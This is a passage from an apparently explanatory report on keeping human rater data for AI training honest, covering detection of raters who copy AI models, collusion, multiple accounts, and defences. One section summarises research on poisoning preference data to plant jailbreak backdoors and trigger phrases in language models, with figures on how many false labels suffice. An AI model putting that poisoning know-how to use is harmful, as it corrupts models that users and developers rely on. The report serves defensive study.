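The supplier needs several raters on each item, but in most of the tests the model had to label only half the items. The supplier also has to use the model that the raters copied. If two raters copy a different model, one that agrees with the supplier's on 80% of items, their labels still match on every shared item but on only 68% of different items in the same group. Their score is the difference, 0.32, which is higher than the honest pair's. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with several likely models and keeping the lowest result, though this will also lower some honest raters' scores.

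Zhang and colleagues' main practical guarantee covers people who judge some items honestly and copy or guess the rest. It holds if, after accounting for the supplier's AI labels, honest raters agree with one another more than copied answers agree with honest answers or with each other. It doesn't cover someone who forms an opinion and then combines it with the model's answer. They have a stronger guarantee for that case, but it requires copied answers to be almost unrelated after accounting for the label from the supplier's own model. In their tests, copied answers didn't meet this requirement even when they came from the same model as the supplier's labels.

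Copying is harder to detect when the model is more accurate. If the model in the example were right 98% of the time instead of 80%, two honest raters would score only about 0.03. On 100 shared items, chance could easily move a score by more than that, so the supplier could hardly tell honest raters from copiers. The method should be most useful where people know or prefer something that models consistently miss.

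The tests used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and three small open models, all far behind current ones. There doesn't seem to be a published test with newer models. A supplier could run its own test by asking some trusted raters to copy a current model's answers for part of their work, then checking whether the scores identify those raters.

### Permitted suggestions also change the labels

A supplier could build AI suggestions into its own software and ask raters to review them, instead of policing AI use. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment on how this affects the labels. They recruited 410 crowd workers to label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, mainly about vaccines and health in New York. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI model's labels, either as text below the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

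Five people judged each New York excerpt. Without suggestions, a majority of them chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81–87%. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Workers also took longer with suggestions, at 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although part of the increase may be due to an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

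The workers felt more confident with the suggestions, and they failed simple checks of understanding about as often as before. Some may have accepted correct labels that they had overlooked. The experiment had no expert answers to compare with, so it can't show whether this happened. The workers also weren't specialists, who might be more willing to reject a bad suggestion.

Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels using F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels and is 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text, even though its own labels were the same in both cases. The number of excerpts labelled with a theme about basing vaccine decisions on data also rose from 4 to 19, enough to change a reader's idea of what people in those conversations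 cared about.

A developer that collected preference labels this way could conclude that its model had learned what people want, when the raters had partly adopted the model's suggestions. If suggestions are useful, the supplier can ask raters for a judgment before showing the suggestions and another afterward, and keep both. The developer can then see how often the suggestions changed a rater's answer, and use only the first judgments when it needs independent human opinion.

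## Detecting collusion and accounts under common control

When raters collude or copy an AI model, or when one person answers from several accounts (a Sybil attack), the answers are not independent, and the supplier's statistics may count one opinion several times.

### Copying, steering and multiple accounts

Some raters collude to save effort. One does the work, the others copy it, and all of them are paid. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) calls this non-adversarial because the colluders don't care about the result. They can still change it by accident. In one example from real data, two independent raters gave a product 2 and 3 out of 10, while three colluders each gave it 5. The average was 4.0, but it would have been 3.3 if the colluders had been counted as one rater.

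Other raters coordinate to change a result, for example to make a model recommend one company's medicine. They may do most of their work honestly because only a few items matter to them. According to KhudaBukhsh and colleagues, people who manipulate online product ratings typically score most products near the average and give extreme scores only to the ones they want to promote or discredit.

Someone with several accounts can do either of these things alone. *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (Dutta and Chakraborty, 2020), a survey of the trade in fake likes and followers, distinguishes accounts that one person operates from accounts whose real owners collude. A supplier can close 39 of one person's 40 accounts without losing a worker, but closing the accounts of 40 colluders may remove capable people who would work honestly if copying were harder.

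Copying, coordinated steering, and one person using several accounts all undermine methods that assume independent errors. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that these methods include simple majority voting and Dawid and Skene's model. Copying repeats one person's mistakes. People who steer a result make the same false choices on purpose, so their errors don't cancel out. Even someone who conscientiously redoes every item on three accounts will repeat the same misunderstandings.

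If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no items, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If two of them always give the same answer, that answer always wins (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021, *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*). The majority is then right only 80% of the time, or 50% if the shared answer is a guess. Models that estimate each rater's accuracy can do even worse than majority voting, because colluders who always agree look like experts.

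### How much agreement is suspicious

Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time should agree on about 68 of 100 shared yes-or-no items. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.68 × 0.32), or about 4.7, so most honest pairs will agree on between 59 and 77. Agreement on 90 or more is suspicious because it would happen by chance in only about one in five million pairs.

However, this calculation assumes all items are equally hard. Suppose instead that 60 are so easy that everybody gets them right, and 40 are so hard that everybody guesses. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, but two honest raters now agree on 80 items on average, and on 90 or more in about one of every 900 pairs. Two specialists who are each right 95% of the time should agree on about 90 anyway.

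Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. The table shows how many times more likely each result is if one rater copies the other than if they work independently.

| Type of item | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (raters are right 80% of the time) | 1.25 times | 5 times |
| Easy (raters are right 99% of the time) | 1.01 times | 100 times |

If each rater is wrong on 20% of ordinary items, two independent raters will both be wrong on 4% of them, while a rater and a copier will both be wrong on 20%. To use shared mistakes as evidence of copying, the supplier needs to know some correct answers. It also needs to know which mistakes are common, since people who learned the same outdated rule can make the same mistakes without having met.

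Comparing every pair of raters also produces false matches. A pool of 1,000 raters contains 499,500 pairs. If the supplier flags agreement that an honest pair would reach once in 1,000 times, it will flag about 500 innocent pairs. To expect fewer than one, it needs a threshold of about one in 500,000, which requires pairs to have rated many of the same items. On 20 ordinary items, two honest raters give identical answers about once in 2,200 times. If every pair had 20 items in common, about 220 honest pairs would match perfectly.

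A supplier can avoid most of these false alarms by comparing only pairs that share something else, such as a laptop or a bank account. With 200 such pairs, the chance of any false alarm at the one-in-1,000 threshold would be less than one in five.

### What honest agreement looks like

Song and colleagues developed a method that estimates H, the share of items on which a pair colludes. It assumes that colluders always agree when they collude, so

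P(agree) = H + (1 − H) × P(agree if independent)

If a pair should agree on 68% of items but agrees on 90%, H is 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. The method sets H to zero unless the evidence for collusion is fairly strong. Because it examines pairs, it can account for someone who copies only occasionally or copies different people on different items.

The number of pairs of raters flagged depends heavily on how the method models honest raters. Song and colleagues tried it on labels from 39 people who had each classified the birds in 108 photographs as Indigo Buntings or Blue Grosbeaks. When the method assumed that all honest raters were equally accurate, it flagged 446 of the 741 pairs. When it gave each rater their own accuracy, it flagged 305. When it also let each rater's accuracy differ between the two species, it flagged none.

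The last version also identified the birds best, with 88% correct compared with 76% and 58% for the other two. The simpler versions probably flagged people as colluding when they only shared a common tendency, such as labeling too many birds as grosbeaks. A supplier that trusted the first version would have accused 446 pairs of people of colluding, probably without good reason.

In another dataset, 53 people judged whether photographs contained a duck, and some of the photographs showed geese or grebes. When the most flexible version of the model was given the share of photographs that contained ducks, it flagged 878 of 1,310 pairs of people as colluding. It also labelled 91% of the photographs correctly, compared with 61% for the same model without collusion detection. It is unlikely that two thirds of the pairs were colluding. Perhaps many people independently mistook the same grebe for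 a duck. Giving repeated mistakes less weight can therefore improve the labels even when nobody has cheated, but a flag is poor evidence of misconduct.

### Finding groups

Real data on collusion are scarce because few people admit to it. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues obtained some from a large e-commerce company, where 123 people had rated 20 products from 1 to 10. Afterwards, 36 of them admitted colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven people.

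The researchers' software first subtracted each product's average rating, so that two people didn't look alike just because they both liked a popular product. It then measured the similarity of each pair's remaining ratings on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, and flagged pairs above 0.85. It found about 95% of the known colluders. About one in seven of the people it flagged had not admitted colluding, though some of them may have done so. The data contained an unusually high share of colluders, so the share of false alarms would probably be higher in an ordinary pool.

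When the researchers counted each detected group as a single rater, the largest error in a product's average rating fell from 18% to 3%. A supplier can correct its data this way without proving who copied whom.

Similarity between pairs of raters can also reveal larger clusters. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* describes a defence against Sybil attacks that groups similar raters and then tests the groups with gold items. This needs fewer gold items than testing every rater thoroughly, but it fails if the attacker recognises the gold items.

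Timing can help a supplier decide which accounts to compare. Dutta and Chakraborty report that bots tend to act at the same time, while colluding people do not. Looking for simultaneous submissions may therefore catch automated accounts but miss friends who share answers over an evening.

If one person runs two accounts by hand, the accounts may never be active at the same time. If two people each worked four hours a day, picked at random from the same twelve, their hours would fail to overlap on only about 14% of days. Ten such days in a row would be extremely unlikely. But a couple who take turns on one laptop would produce the same record, so the supplier should compare their answers before accusing them.

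Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, go beyond pairs and use the pattern of agreement across the whole pool. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. It calculates how often each pair of raters agrees.
2. It separates the regular pattern in these figures from isolated oddities. If honest raters follow Dawid and Skene's model, a few numbers for each rater are enough to predict how often any two of them agree. With two possible answers, four numbers are enough.
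3. It sorts the raters into two groups, putting together people whose agreement with the rest of the pool follows the same pattern.
4. It decides which group is honest, either by choosing the larger one or by choosing the one that includes a rater the supplier already trusts.
5. It combines the suspects' labels into a single vote, which it counts alongside the honest raters' labels.

The algorithm assumes that honest raters do better than chance and make independent errors. It also needs more than K² honest raters, where K is the number of possible answers, so at least 5 for yes-or-no questions and 26 for a five-point scale. It also assumes that colluders don't see honest raters' answers, which would be false if a colluder copied from an honest friend.

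Traganitis and Giannakis tested a collusion-detection algorithm on 60 simulated raters and 5,000 items with three possible answers. When colluders gave the same wrong answer on certain items and the correct answer on all the others, the algorithm identified them almost perfectly. When colluders falsified only a few items and imitated ordinary raters' mistakes on the rest, it put everyone in one group and detected nobody. On six real datasets with simulated colluders, the version with one trusted rater usually produced more accurate labels than the other methods tested.

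People who want to steer a model on one subject are much like the colluders it missed. If two of them coordinate on 20 of 1,000 shared items, their overall agreement rises only from 68% to about 68.6%. To catch them, the supplier would have to check agreement within each subject separately, and more comparisons produce more false alarms.

### When colluders supply half of the labels

A few colluders can have a large influence if they label many items. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) added simulated colluders to four real datasets until the colluders supplied half of all labels. Every colluder labelled every item, and they all gave the same randomly chosen answer for each one. In one dataset, 164 real workers had supplied a total of ten labels for each of 800 items, so ten colluders were enough to supply half.

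Accuracy fell substantially on all four datasets as the number of colluders grew, whether the method was majority voting, Dawid and Skene's model, or GLAD, which also estimates how hard each item is. Dawid and Skene's model and GLAD held up well when the added workers guessed independently. Both methods identified independent guessers as unreliable, but coordination made the guesses look reliable.

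Ueda and colleagues reduced the damage by giving less weight to labels from people who were likely to answer many items. This improved all three methods, but the experiment favoured this approach because the colluders had labelled every item. The weighting would help less against colluders who each did an ordinary amount of work, and it would also reduce the influence of honest people who work long hours. In two of the original datasets, without added colluders, it brought little or no improvement.

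Song and colleagues simulated ten workers, five of whom always colluded. When the five shared random guesses, majority voting was right only about half the time, but the new method was right more than 80% of the time given enough items. When the five always gave the same wrong answer, the new method failed too, because it started from the assumption that most workers were honest and the labels fitted the opposite assumption about equally well.

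### When most raters are dishonest

When fewer than half of the raters in a pool are reliable, no statistical method can identify them from the labels alone. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) explains why. The dishonest raters can behave exactly like honest ones but with the items shuffled, for example by all giving item 1 the ratings that honest raters would give item 57. They then agree with one another as often as honest raters do and show the same natural variation. The labels therefore contain two equally convincing groups, and a supplier that trusts the larger one will choose the dishonest raters.

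Dong and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably detect collusion if every worker takes part. A few trusted judgments can show which of two groups of raters is honest. Suppose the groups disagree about many yes-or-no items, and an expert who is right 90% of the time judges ten of them, chosen at random. If the honest group is right about all ten, there is a more than 99% chance that the expert will side with it on at least six. The supplier should choose the items after the raters submit their labels, so that the dishonest group can't prepare for the check.

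Steinhardt and colleagues proved that this can work in large pools. Their method finds large groups of raters who rank items similarly, then checks the groups against the supplier's own ratings. If 20% of raters are reliable, the pool can contain at most five separate groups that large, so the supplier has few to choose between. The number of items the supplier must rate itself doesn't grow with the pool. It is roughly proportional to 1/(βε²), where β is the share of items the supplier wants to select and ε is the loss of quality it will accept. For β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 200, before constants and a logarithmic factor.

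The theorem is less practical for the raters, who must each give a number of ratings proportional to 1/(βα³ε⁴), where α is the share of reliable raters. With α at 0.2, that is 2.5 million ratings each, again before constants. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably requires more ratings than necessary. The result is still useful to a supplier because it shows that a modest amount of trusted work can be enough even when most raters are dishonest.

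### Making collusion harder

Random assignment is the simplest defence against collusion. If raters can choose their tasks, ten colluders can all choose the same ones and control the results. But if a supplier sends each item to three people drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, the ten will form a majority on only about one item in 3,700, or about five items in a job of 20,000. Random assignment is much weaker against large groups. If 200 of the 1,000 raters colluded, they would form a majority on about 10% of the items.

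Suppliers can also limit how many items any two raters share. In the scheme of Liu and Chen, no item goes to everyone, and any two raters who share an item also have items they don't share, so raters can't assume that a friend has the same list. On the 20,000-item job, random assignment alone would leave a typical pair with no items in common.

When two people rarely receive the same items, copying is difficult, but the supplier also has almost no evidence of it. One solution is to give a pair the same 50 or 100 items only when a shared device or odd timing has raised suspicion. Alternatively, the supplier can make sure that two people it suspects never receive the same item. This promotes freedom from collusion, which Daniel and colleagues list among the qualities of a good group, without accusing anyone.

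The supplier can also make it harder for raters to match items by removing item numbers, varying the order, and randomly swapping the positions of the two answers. A rater who copies another rater's "B" will then choose the answer that person preferred only half the time. Colluders can still match items by their text, but those who collude to save effort may decide the extra work isn't worth it.

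Colluders also adapt by disagreeing on purpose. The groups that KhudaBukhsh and colleagues studied often changed copied ratings by a point or two, and the researchers expected others might add a few very different ratings to evade detection software. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) accounts for people who copy from several others and change some answers.

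Someone who copies an 80% accurate rater would have to change about a third of the answers at random to bring agreement down to the expected 68%, which would lower the copier's own accuracy to about 61%. Gold items could reveal this, unless colluders have learned to recognise them.

Copying only some of the work is harder to detect. If a rater copies a third of the items from another rater and does the rest properly, the two will agree on about 79 of 100 items. About one honest pair in a hundred agrees that often by chance, so the supplier can't act on that result alone. But the rater also saves less work, and the supplier still gets two independent opinions on most items.

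### Innocent reasons for similar answers

Raters may agree because the developer has taught them to. Coyne recounts that OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's raters and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Two raters who read the same reply there might give the same unusual answer, as the researchers intended.

Talking to other workers isn't proof of cheating. Song and colleagues cite research showing that many workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk communicate and collaborate in online forums. Some may share answers, but others may only be asking what an instruction means. Suppliers should say which kinds of discussion they allow, because new raters can't be expected to guess.

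*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions could change raters' states and distort several people's labels in similar ways. For instance, raters at the end of a long shift might all start to prefer shorter answers. People may also agree because they attended the same course, share a dialect, or used the same AI model.

When two raters make suspiciously similar mistakes, a supplier can test whether they are copying each other by giving them the same new items at the same time on separate supervised calls. Their agreement should fall if they had been copying, but they should keep making similar mistakes if they have the same training or the same misunderstanding.

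## How much damage a dishonest rater can do and how training can limit it

Some dishonest raters will pass every check, and the developer will train on their labels. The greatest concern is a saboteur who gives false labels on only one kind of prompt, where few honest labels contradict the false ones.

### What a few false labels can change

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, gave an early measure of this harm. They studied a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, that made a model comply with harmful requests. They used about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, in which raters had chosen the less harmful of two answers, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

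The reward model's accuracy is how often it scored the harmless answer above the harmful one. With 212 false comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, its accuracy on prompts containing the phrase fell from about 75% to 44%, so it favoured the harmful answer more often than not. On ordinary prompts, its accuracy stayed at about 75% even when 10% of the data was false, so a developer who tested it only on those prompts would not have noticed the problem.

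At both model sizes, about 5% of the data had to be false for the backdoor to carry over into the final model, a share Rando and Tramèr thought might be impractical. A share of 3% was enough when the backdoor covered a single topic, or when the last stage of training ran for twice as long, though the longer training produced a weaker backdoor than 5% did. They also helped the attacker by assuming that nobody checked the labels and that the developer used the same prompts to train both the reward model and the final model.

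*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found that models can learn a false preference but only partly reflect it in what they write. This happened in two models trained on 10% false pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

The same tampered data can affect some models far more than others. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of a preference dataset to make 22 open models mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration after a trigger. On average, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion to 12 at 13 billion. The researchers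 changed the text of the preferred answers, so their results are a better guide to what a dishonest writer could do than to what someone could do only by choosing between answers.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who can only reverse labels. It shows that such a rater could often achieve the same result with far fewer reversals than earlier attacks used, especially when the dataset is much larger than the number of features in the reward model, because many comparisons then contain overlapping information. But the theory assumes an attacker who sees the whole labelled dataset and can adjust the probability of each label by any fraction. The main results also assume a reward model that adds up fixed features of an answer. A real rater sees little beyond their own tasks and would probably need to reverse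 more labels.

### Whether the share or the number matters

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that when models learn by imitating text, an attack's success depends on the number of false documents rather than their share of the data. A larger dataset therefore doesn't make the attack harder, as it would if the attacker had to supply a fixed share such as 5%. With 250 false documents, models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters all produced gibberish after a trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

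Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models on example answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results. This is worrying for projects in which raters write example answers, and they mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route of attack. They did not test preference labels.

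Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested preference feedback, mainly on a model with 7 billion parameters. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and approve or disapprove of the answers. In multiple-choice tests on false financial news, 100 pieces of false feedback raised the rate at which the model chose the false statement from 34% to 73%, even when mixed with 10,000 honest examples.

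The effect was usually much weaker on open questions. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them false, only 16% of the model's answers contained the false content. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of answers after 200 false examples in 2,000. Switching to DPO also weakened the attack. In multiple-choice tests about an invented animal, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% with DPO, compared with false answers 51–65% of the time with their main training method.

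Theoretical work on preference labels gives more weight to the size of the dataset. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many false comparisons an attacker would have to add to force a chosen behaviour, and their limits depend on how much honest data there already is. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved a minimum for an attacker who reverses existing labels under DPO:

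number of reversed labels ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

Here g is the total pull the honest labels would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wanted, and β is a training setting. Each reversal can offset at most 2β of that pull. Both papers assume simplified models and an attacker who knows the data.

The formula may reconcile these findings. Honest labels that contradict the attacker's aim add to g, so doubling them roughly doubles the minimum, while labels on unrelated subjects add almost nothing. Hillel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why 10,000 honest examples gave so little protection. If this is right, the damage depends on the share of false labels among those on the same subject. Twenty false labels about a medicine that appears in only 40 comparisons could be enough to change the model's answers about it, even in a dataset of a million comparisons.

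There doesn't appear to be a published test of false preference labels on a current frontier model. The largest model that Fu and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how false labels would affect today's frontier models.

### From labels to people

Suppose each rater contributed 180 labels to the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used. Two dishonest raters could have supplied the 212 false comparisons that damaged the reward model, and twelve could have supplied the 5% that affected the final model. The table shows how many dishonest raters it would take if the developer set a lower cap on each person's contribution and everyone reached it.

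| Labels per person | Raters needed for the whole dataset | Dishonest raters needed for 212 labels | Dishonest raters needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 237 | 2 | 12 |
| 50 | 851 | 5 | 43 |
| 20 | 2,127 | 11 | 107 |

Without a cap, the number could be much smaller than twelve. One person rating 40 comparisons an hour could supply 5% of this dataset in 53 hours.

A cap helps most against prolific individuals and small organised groups. It doesn't change the share of the pool that has to be dishonest, which is about 5% in every row of the table. If one applicant in 50 is a saboteur, recruiting nine times as many people brings in about nine times as many saboteurs, although they are less likely to work together. The supplier also has to check and train all the extra people.

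The developer should probably also cap each person's share of the labels on any one subject. A saboteur who supplies 50 labels can do little damage to a dataset of 42,500, but could dominate a subject with only 60.

Caps work only if the supplier can tell people apart. With a cap of 50 labels per rater, one person with 43 accounts can do as much damage as 43 people. Mugo, who told undercover reporters that Outlier had blocked all 40 of his accounts, could have supplied 2,000 labels under that cap. To enforce a cap, the developer needs only a pseudonym for each rater that stays the same across projects and, ideally, across suppliers.

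### Second opinions and separate prompts

The developer can also give each comparison to several raters and use the majority's choice. Suppose 5% of raters are dishonest and all want the same outcome. If raters are chosen randomly, dishonest raters form a majority on about 0.7% of comparisons with three raters each, and on about 0.1% with five. Using three raters would therefore keep the share of comparisons decided by dishonest raters far below the 5% that reached the final model. But 0.7% of this dataset is still about 300 comparisons, more than the 212 that damaged the reward model.

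Majority voting also gives less protection when honest raters disagree. If each honest rater is equally likely to choose either response, one dishonest vote among three raises the chance that its side wins from 50% to 75%. Three opinions per comparison cost three times as much as one, so a developer might buy them only for sensitive subjects and for prompts with unusual phrases.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. In the dataset they used, the same person did both, so a saboteur who wrote a prompt containing a secret phrase could also choose the answer. Suppose instead that each of the 237 raters writes 180 prompts and judges the answers to 180 written by others, assigned at random. It would then take about 18 dishonest raters, rather than two, to produce 212 comparisons in which one of them wrote the prompt and another judged the answers.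 Reaching 5% of all comparisons would take about 54 rather than twelve.

These figures probably understate the protection, because honest raters would judge most of the saboteurs' prompts. The honest raters' labels would teach the reward model that the phrase makes no difference. But separating the roles does little to stop someone who wants to promote a company's medicine, since ordinary prompts will mention the medicine anyway.

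### Training that tolerates false labels

Developers can change the training formula so that one surprising label has less effect. The Crowd-BT formula does this if the developer gives every rater the same fixed quality, such as 0.95, which assumes that 5% of labels are reversed. If the reward model gives A only a 0.1% chance of winning and a rater chooses A, the penalty is 3.0 instead of the 6.9 under the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, and the gradient on the scores falls to less than 2% of its ordinary size.

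This works well against random mistakes but less well against a saboteur whose false labels all concern one phrase or subject, because the false labels don't look surprising when there are few honest ones to compare them with. The formula may also discount an expert who is right when most raters are wrong, since her labels will look surprising.

Most methods for making preference training robust are designed for random errors, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). The paper proposes a method for deliberate attacks on DPO. The method calculates how far reversing each label could move the model. This depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one won, so a saboteur can't make a pair look harmless by changing its label. The developer chooses K, the largest number of labels it thinks could be false, and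 removes the K pairs with the greatest possible impact. A gentler version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

Suppose reversing a label could move the model by four units for each of 2,000 pairs and by one unit for each of the others. An attacker who can reverse 2,000 labels could move the model by 8,000 units. If the developer removes those 2,000 pairs, the same attacker could move it by at most 2,000 units.

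Most of the removed labels may be honest, and the model may learn most from pairs with very different answers. The developer loses this information even if nobody has attacked. The method's guarantees apply to log-linear models, whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Among other kinds of models, the researchers have tried it only on small ones.

The guarantees also depend on K being large enough, and a cap on each rater's contributions helps the developer choose it. If no rater can supply more than 50 labels, and the developer thinks at most ten raters are working together, K should be 500. Without a cap, or without a reliable way to tell people apart, the developer has to guess K.

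### Tracing and removing one rater's influence

If a rater turns out to be dishonest, the developer can measure the effect of their labels most directly by training a second reward model without those labels and comparing its scores with the original model's. The rater's own tasks are a good place to start the comparison, because they may contain a trigger phrase that the developer doesn't know about.

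Testing one rater at a time can miss a group of dishonest raters. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment with the smaller model, accuracy on prompts with the phrase was 42.3% when 1% of the comparisons were false and 42.5% when 0.5% were. If two people had each supplied half of the false data, removing either one's data would have changed almost nothing, so both might have looked harmless. Developers should therefore also test the effect of removing data from suspected groups, such as raters whose accounts share a device or whose mistakes are unusually similar.

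Repeating this test for everyone in a pool of 237 would mean training 237 reward models. It would take less computation to divide the raters into ten groups, train a reward model on each group's labels, and use the median of the ten scores. Two saboteurs could then corrupt at most two of the ten models, and removing one rater would mean retraining only one model. But each model would learn from a tenth of the data, so it would probably be worse at judging uncommon subjects.

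Deleting a dishonest rater's labels from the dataset doesn't change a model that has already trained on them. The developer has to retrain the reward model, then either retrain the final model from a version that predates the labels or test carefully whether further training has removed their effect. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors, at a rate that depended on how the false examples had been mixed into the data. Developers should therefore keep earlier versions of their models and a record of which rater gave each label.

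### Sincere raters who exaggerate

Some raters misreport their preferences to gain more influence over the model, much as people vote tactically in elections. They want the model to behave well by their own standards, not to damage it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds that two recent methods for combining diverse preferences reward such misreporting.

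In their example, two raters help choose between two ways of answering. Suppose one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. A balanced style scores 1/2 on each quality, while a blunt style scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. One method they studied chooses the style with the higher total.

| Style | Total if both are honest | Total if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth |
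|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 |
| Blunt | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 | 3/4 + 0 = 3/4 |

When both raters are honest, the balanced style wins. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the blunt style wins. The first rater's real benefit then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the second rater's falls from 1/2 to 0. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, one dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group as a whole.

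Research shows that ordinary RLHF behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. This rule can reward voters who misreport their preferences. Raters can exaggerate even though a preference label doesn't record how strongly they feel. For example, a rater who would honestly choose the briefer of two answers only 60% of the time can choose it every time.

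A method is strategyproof if no rater can expect to gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, a strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total benefit. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, by which a rule that nobody can manipulate must essentially let one person decide when there are three or more possible outcomes. With 100 raters, such a rule might choose an answer worth one point to that person and nothing to anyone else, even if another answer would have been worth almost a point to each of the other 99. This is a worst case, and raters with similar tastes would lose much less.

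The researchers therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality, takes the median for each quality, and allows for uncertainty in the estimates. Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 0, 1 and 1. If the first rater falsely reports −100, the average falls from 0.67 to about −33, but the median stays at 1. But the median also ignores how strongly an honest minority feels. The method also requires each person to have only one account, since someone who controls more than half of the accounts can set the median to any value.

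The method's guarantees assume that preferences are weighted sums of known qualities, and that the model can vary each quality independently. They also require many labels from each person, because the possible gain from misreporting is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of qualities and n is the number of labels per rater. With ten qualities and 180 labels, √(d/n) is 0.24. If the developer caps each person at 20 labels to limit sabotage, it rises to 0.71, so the cap makes exaggeration harder to control.

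## What the checks cost and how they work together

No single check can show that a rater is a real person with only one account, has the right expertise and does their own work. Suppliers have to combine checks, and each one adds costs and mistakes.

| Check | What it supports | When it acts | Main cost to the operator | What beats it | Honest people it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and face check | Real person | Sign-up | Software, reviewing failures, guarding the data | Account renting, paid helpers, good forgeries | People with changed names or unfamiliar documents |
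| Duplicate search | One account | Sign-up | Human review of every match | Accounts in other people's names | Twins, couples who share a laptop |
| Credential confirmed by its issuer | Expertise | Sign-up, with rechecks of licences | Staff time and days of delay | Account renting, a qualification in the wrong specialty | Graduates of closed universities |
| Exam or trial task | Expertise | Before the first project | Senior experts' time | Leaked answers, AI help, stand-ins | Experts who narrowly miss the pass mark |
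| Vouching | Expertise, sometimes real person | Sign-up | Auditing the people who vouch | Sold vouches | People who know nobody in the pool |
| Random face checks | Own work | During the work | Reviewing failures | An owner who stays available | People with poor cameras |
| Gold items and audits | Expertise and attention | During the work | Writing items, paying for answers already known | Shared gold items, AI help, selective sabotage | Experts who are right when the key is wrong |
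| Agreement statistics | Expertise | After many shared items | Extra labels | Collusion, shared mistakes | People with minority views or rare knowledge |
| AI-use detection | Own work | After submission | Software and reviewers' time | Disguised text, single clicks | People who used permitted help |
| Collusion search | One account, own work | After many shared items | Extra labels, some trusted judgments | Small groups that coordinate on a few items | Raters with the same training |

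The checks on whether raters do their own work all come after the work has begun. By then, a dishonest rater may already have seen confidential prompts and been paid.

### Why most people flagged may be honest

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a supplier and 5% of them are fraudulent. A check catches 90% of the fraudulent applicants and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore catches 450 of the 500 fraudulent applicants and flags 475 of the 9,500 honest ones. The check gives the right result for almost 95% of applicants, yet just over half of the 925 people it flags are honest.

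The proportion of flagged people who are honest depends heavily on how common fraud is. If only 1% of applicants were fraudulent, the same check would catch 90 of them and flag 495 honest people, so 85% of those flagged would be honest. If 20% were fraudulent, that share would fall to 18%. A project with little fraud may therefore be justified only in reviewing flagged applicants again, even if the same flag would justify rejecting them on a project where fraud is common.

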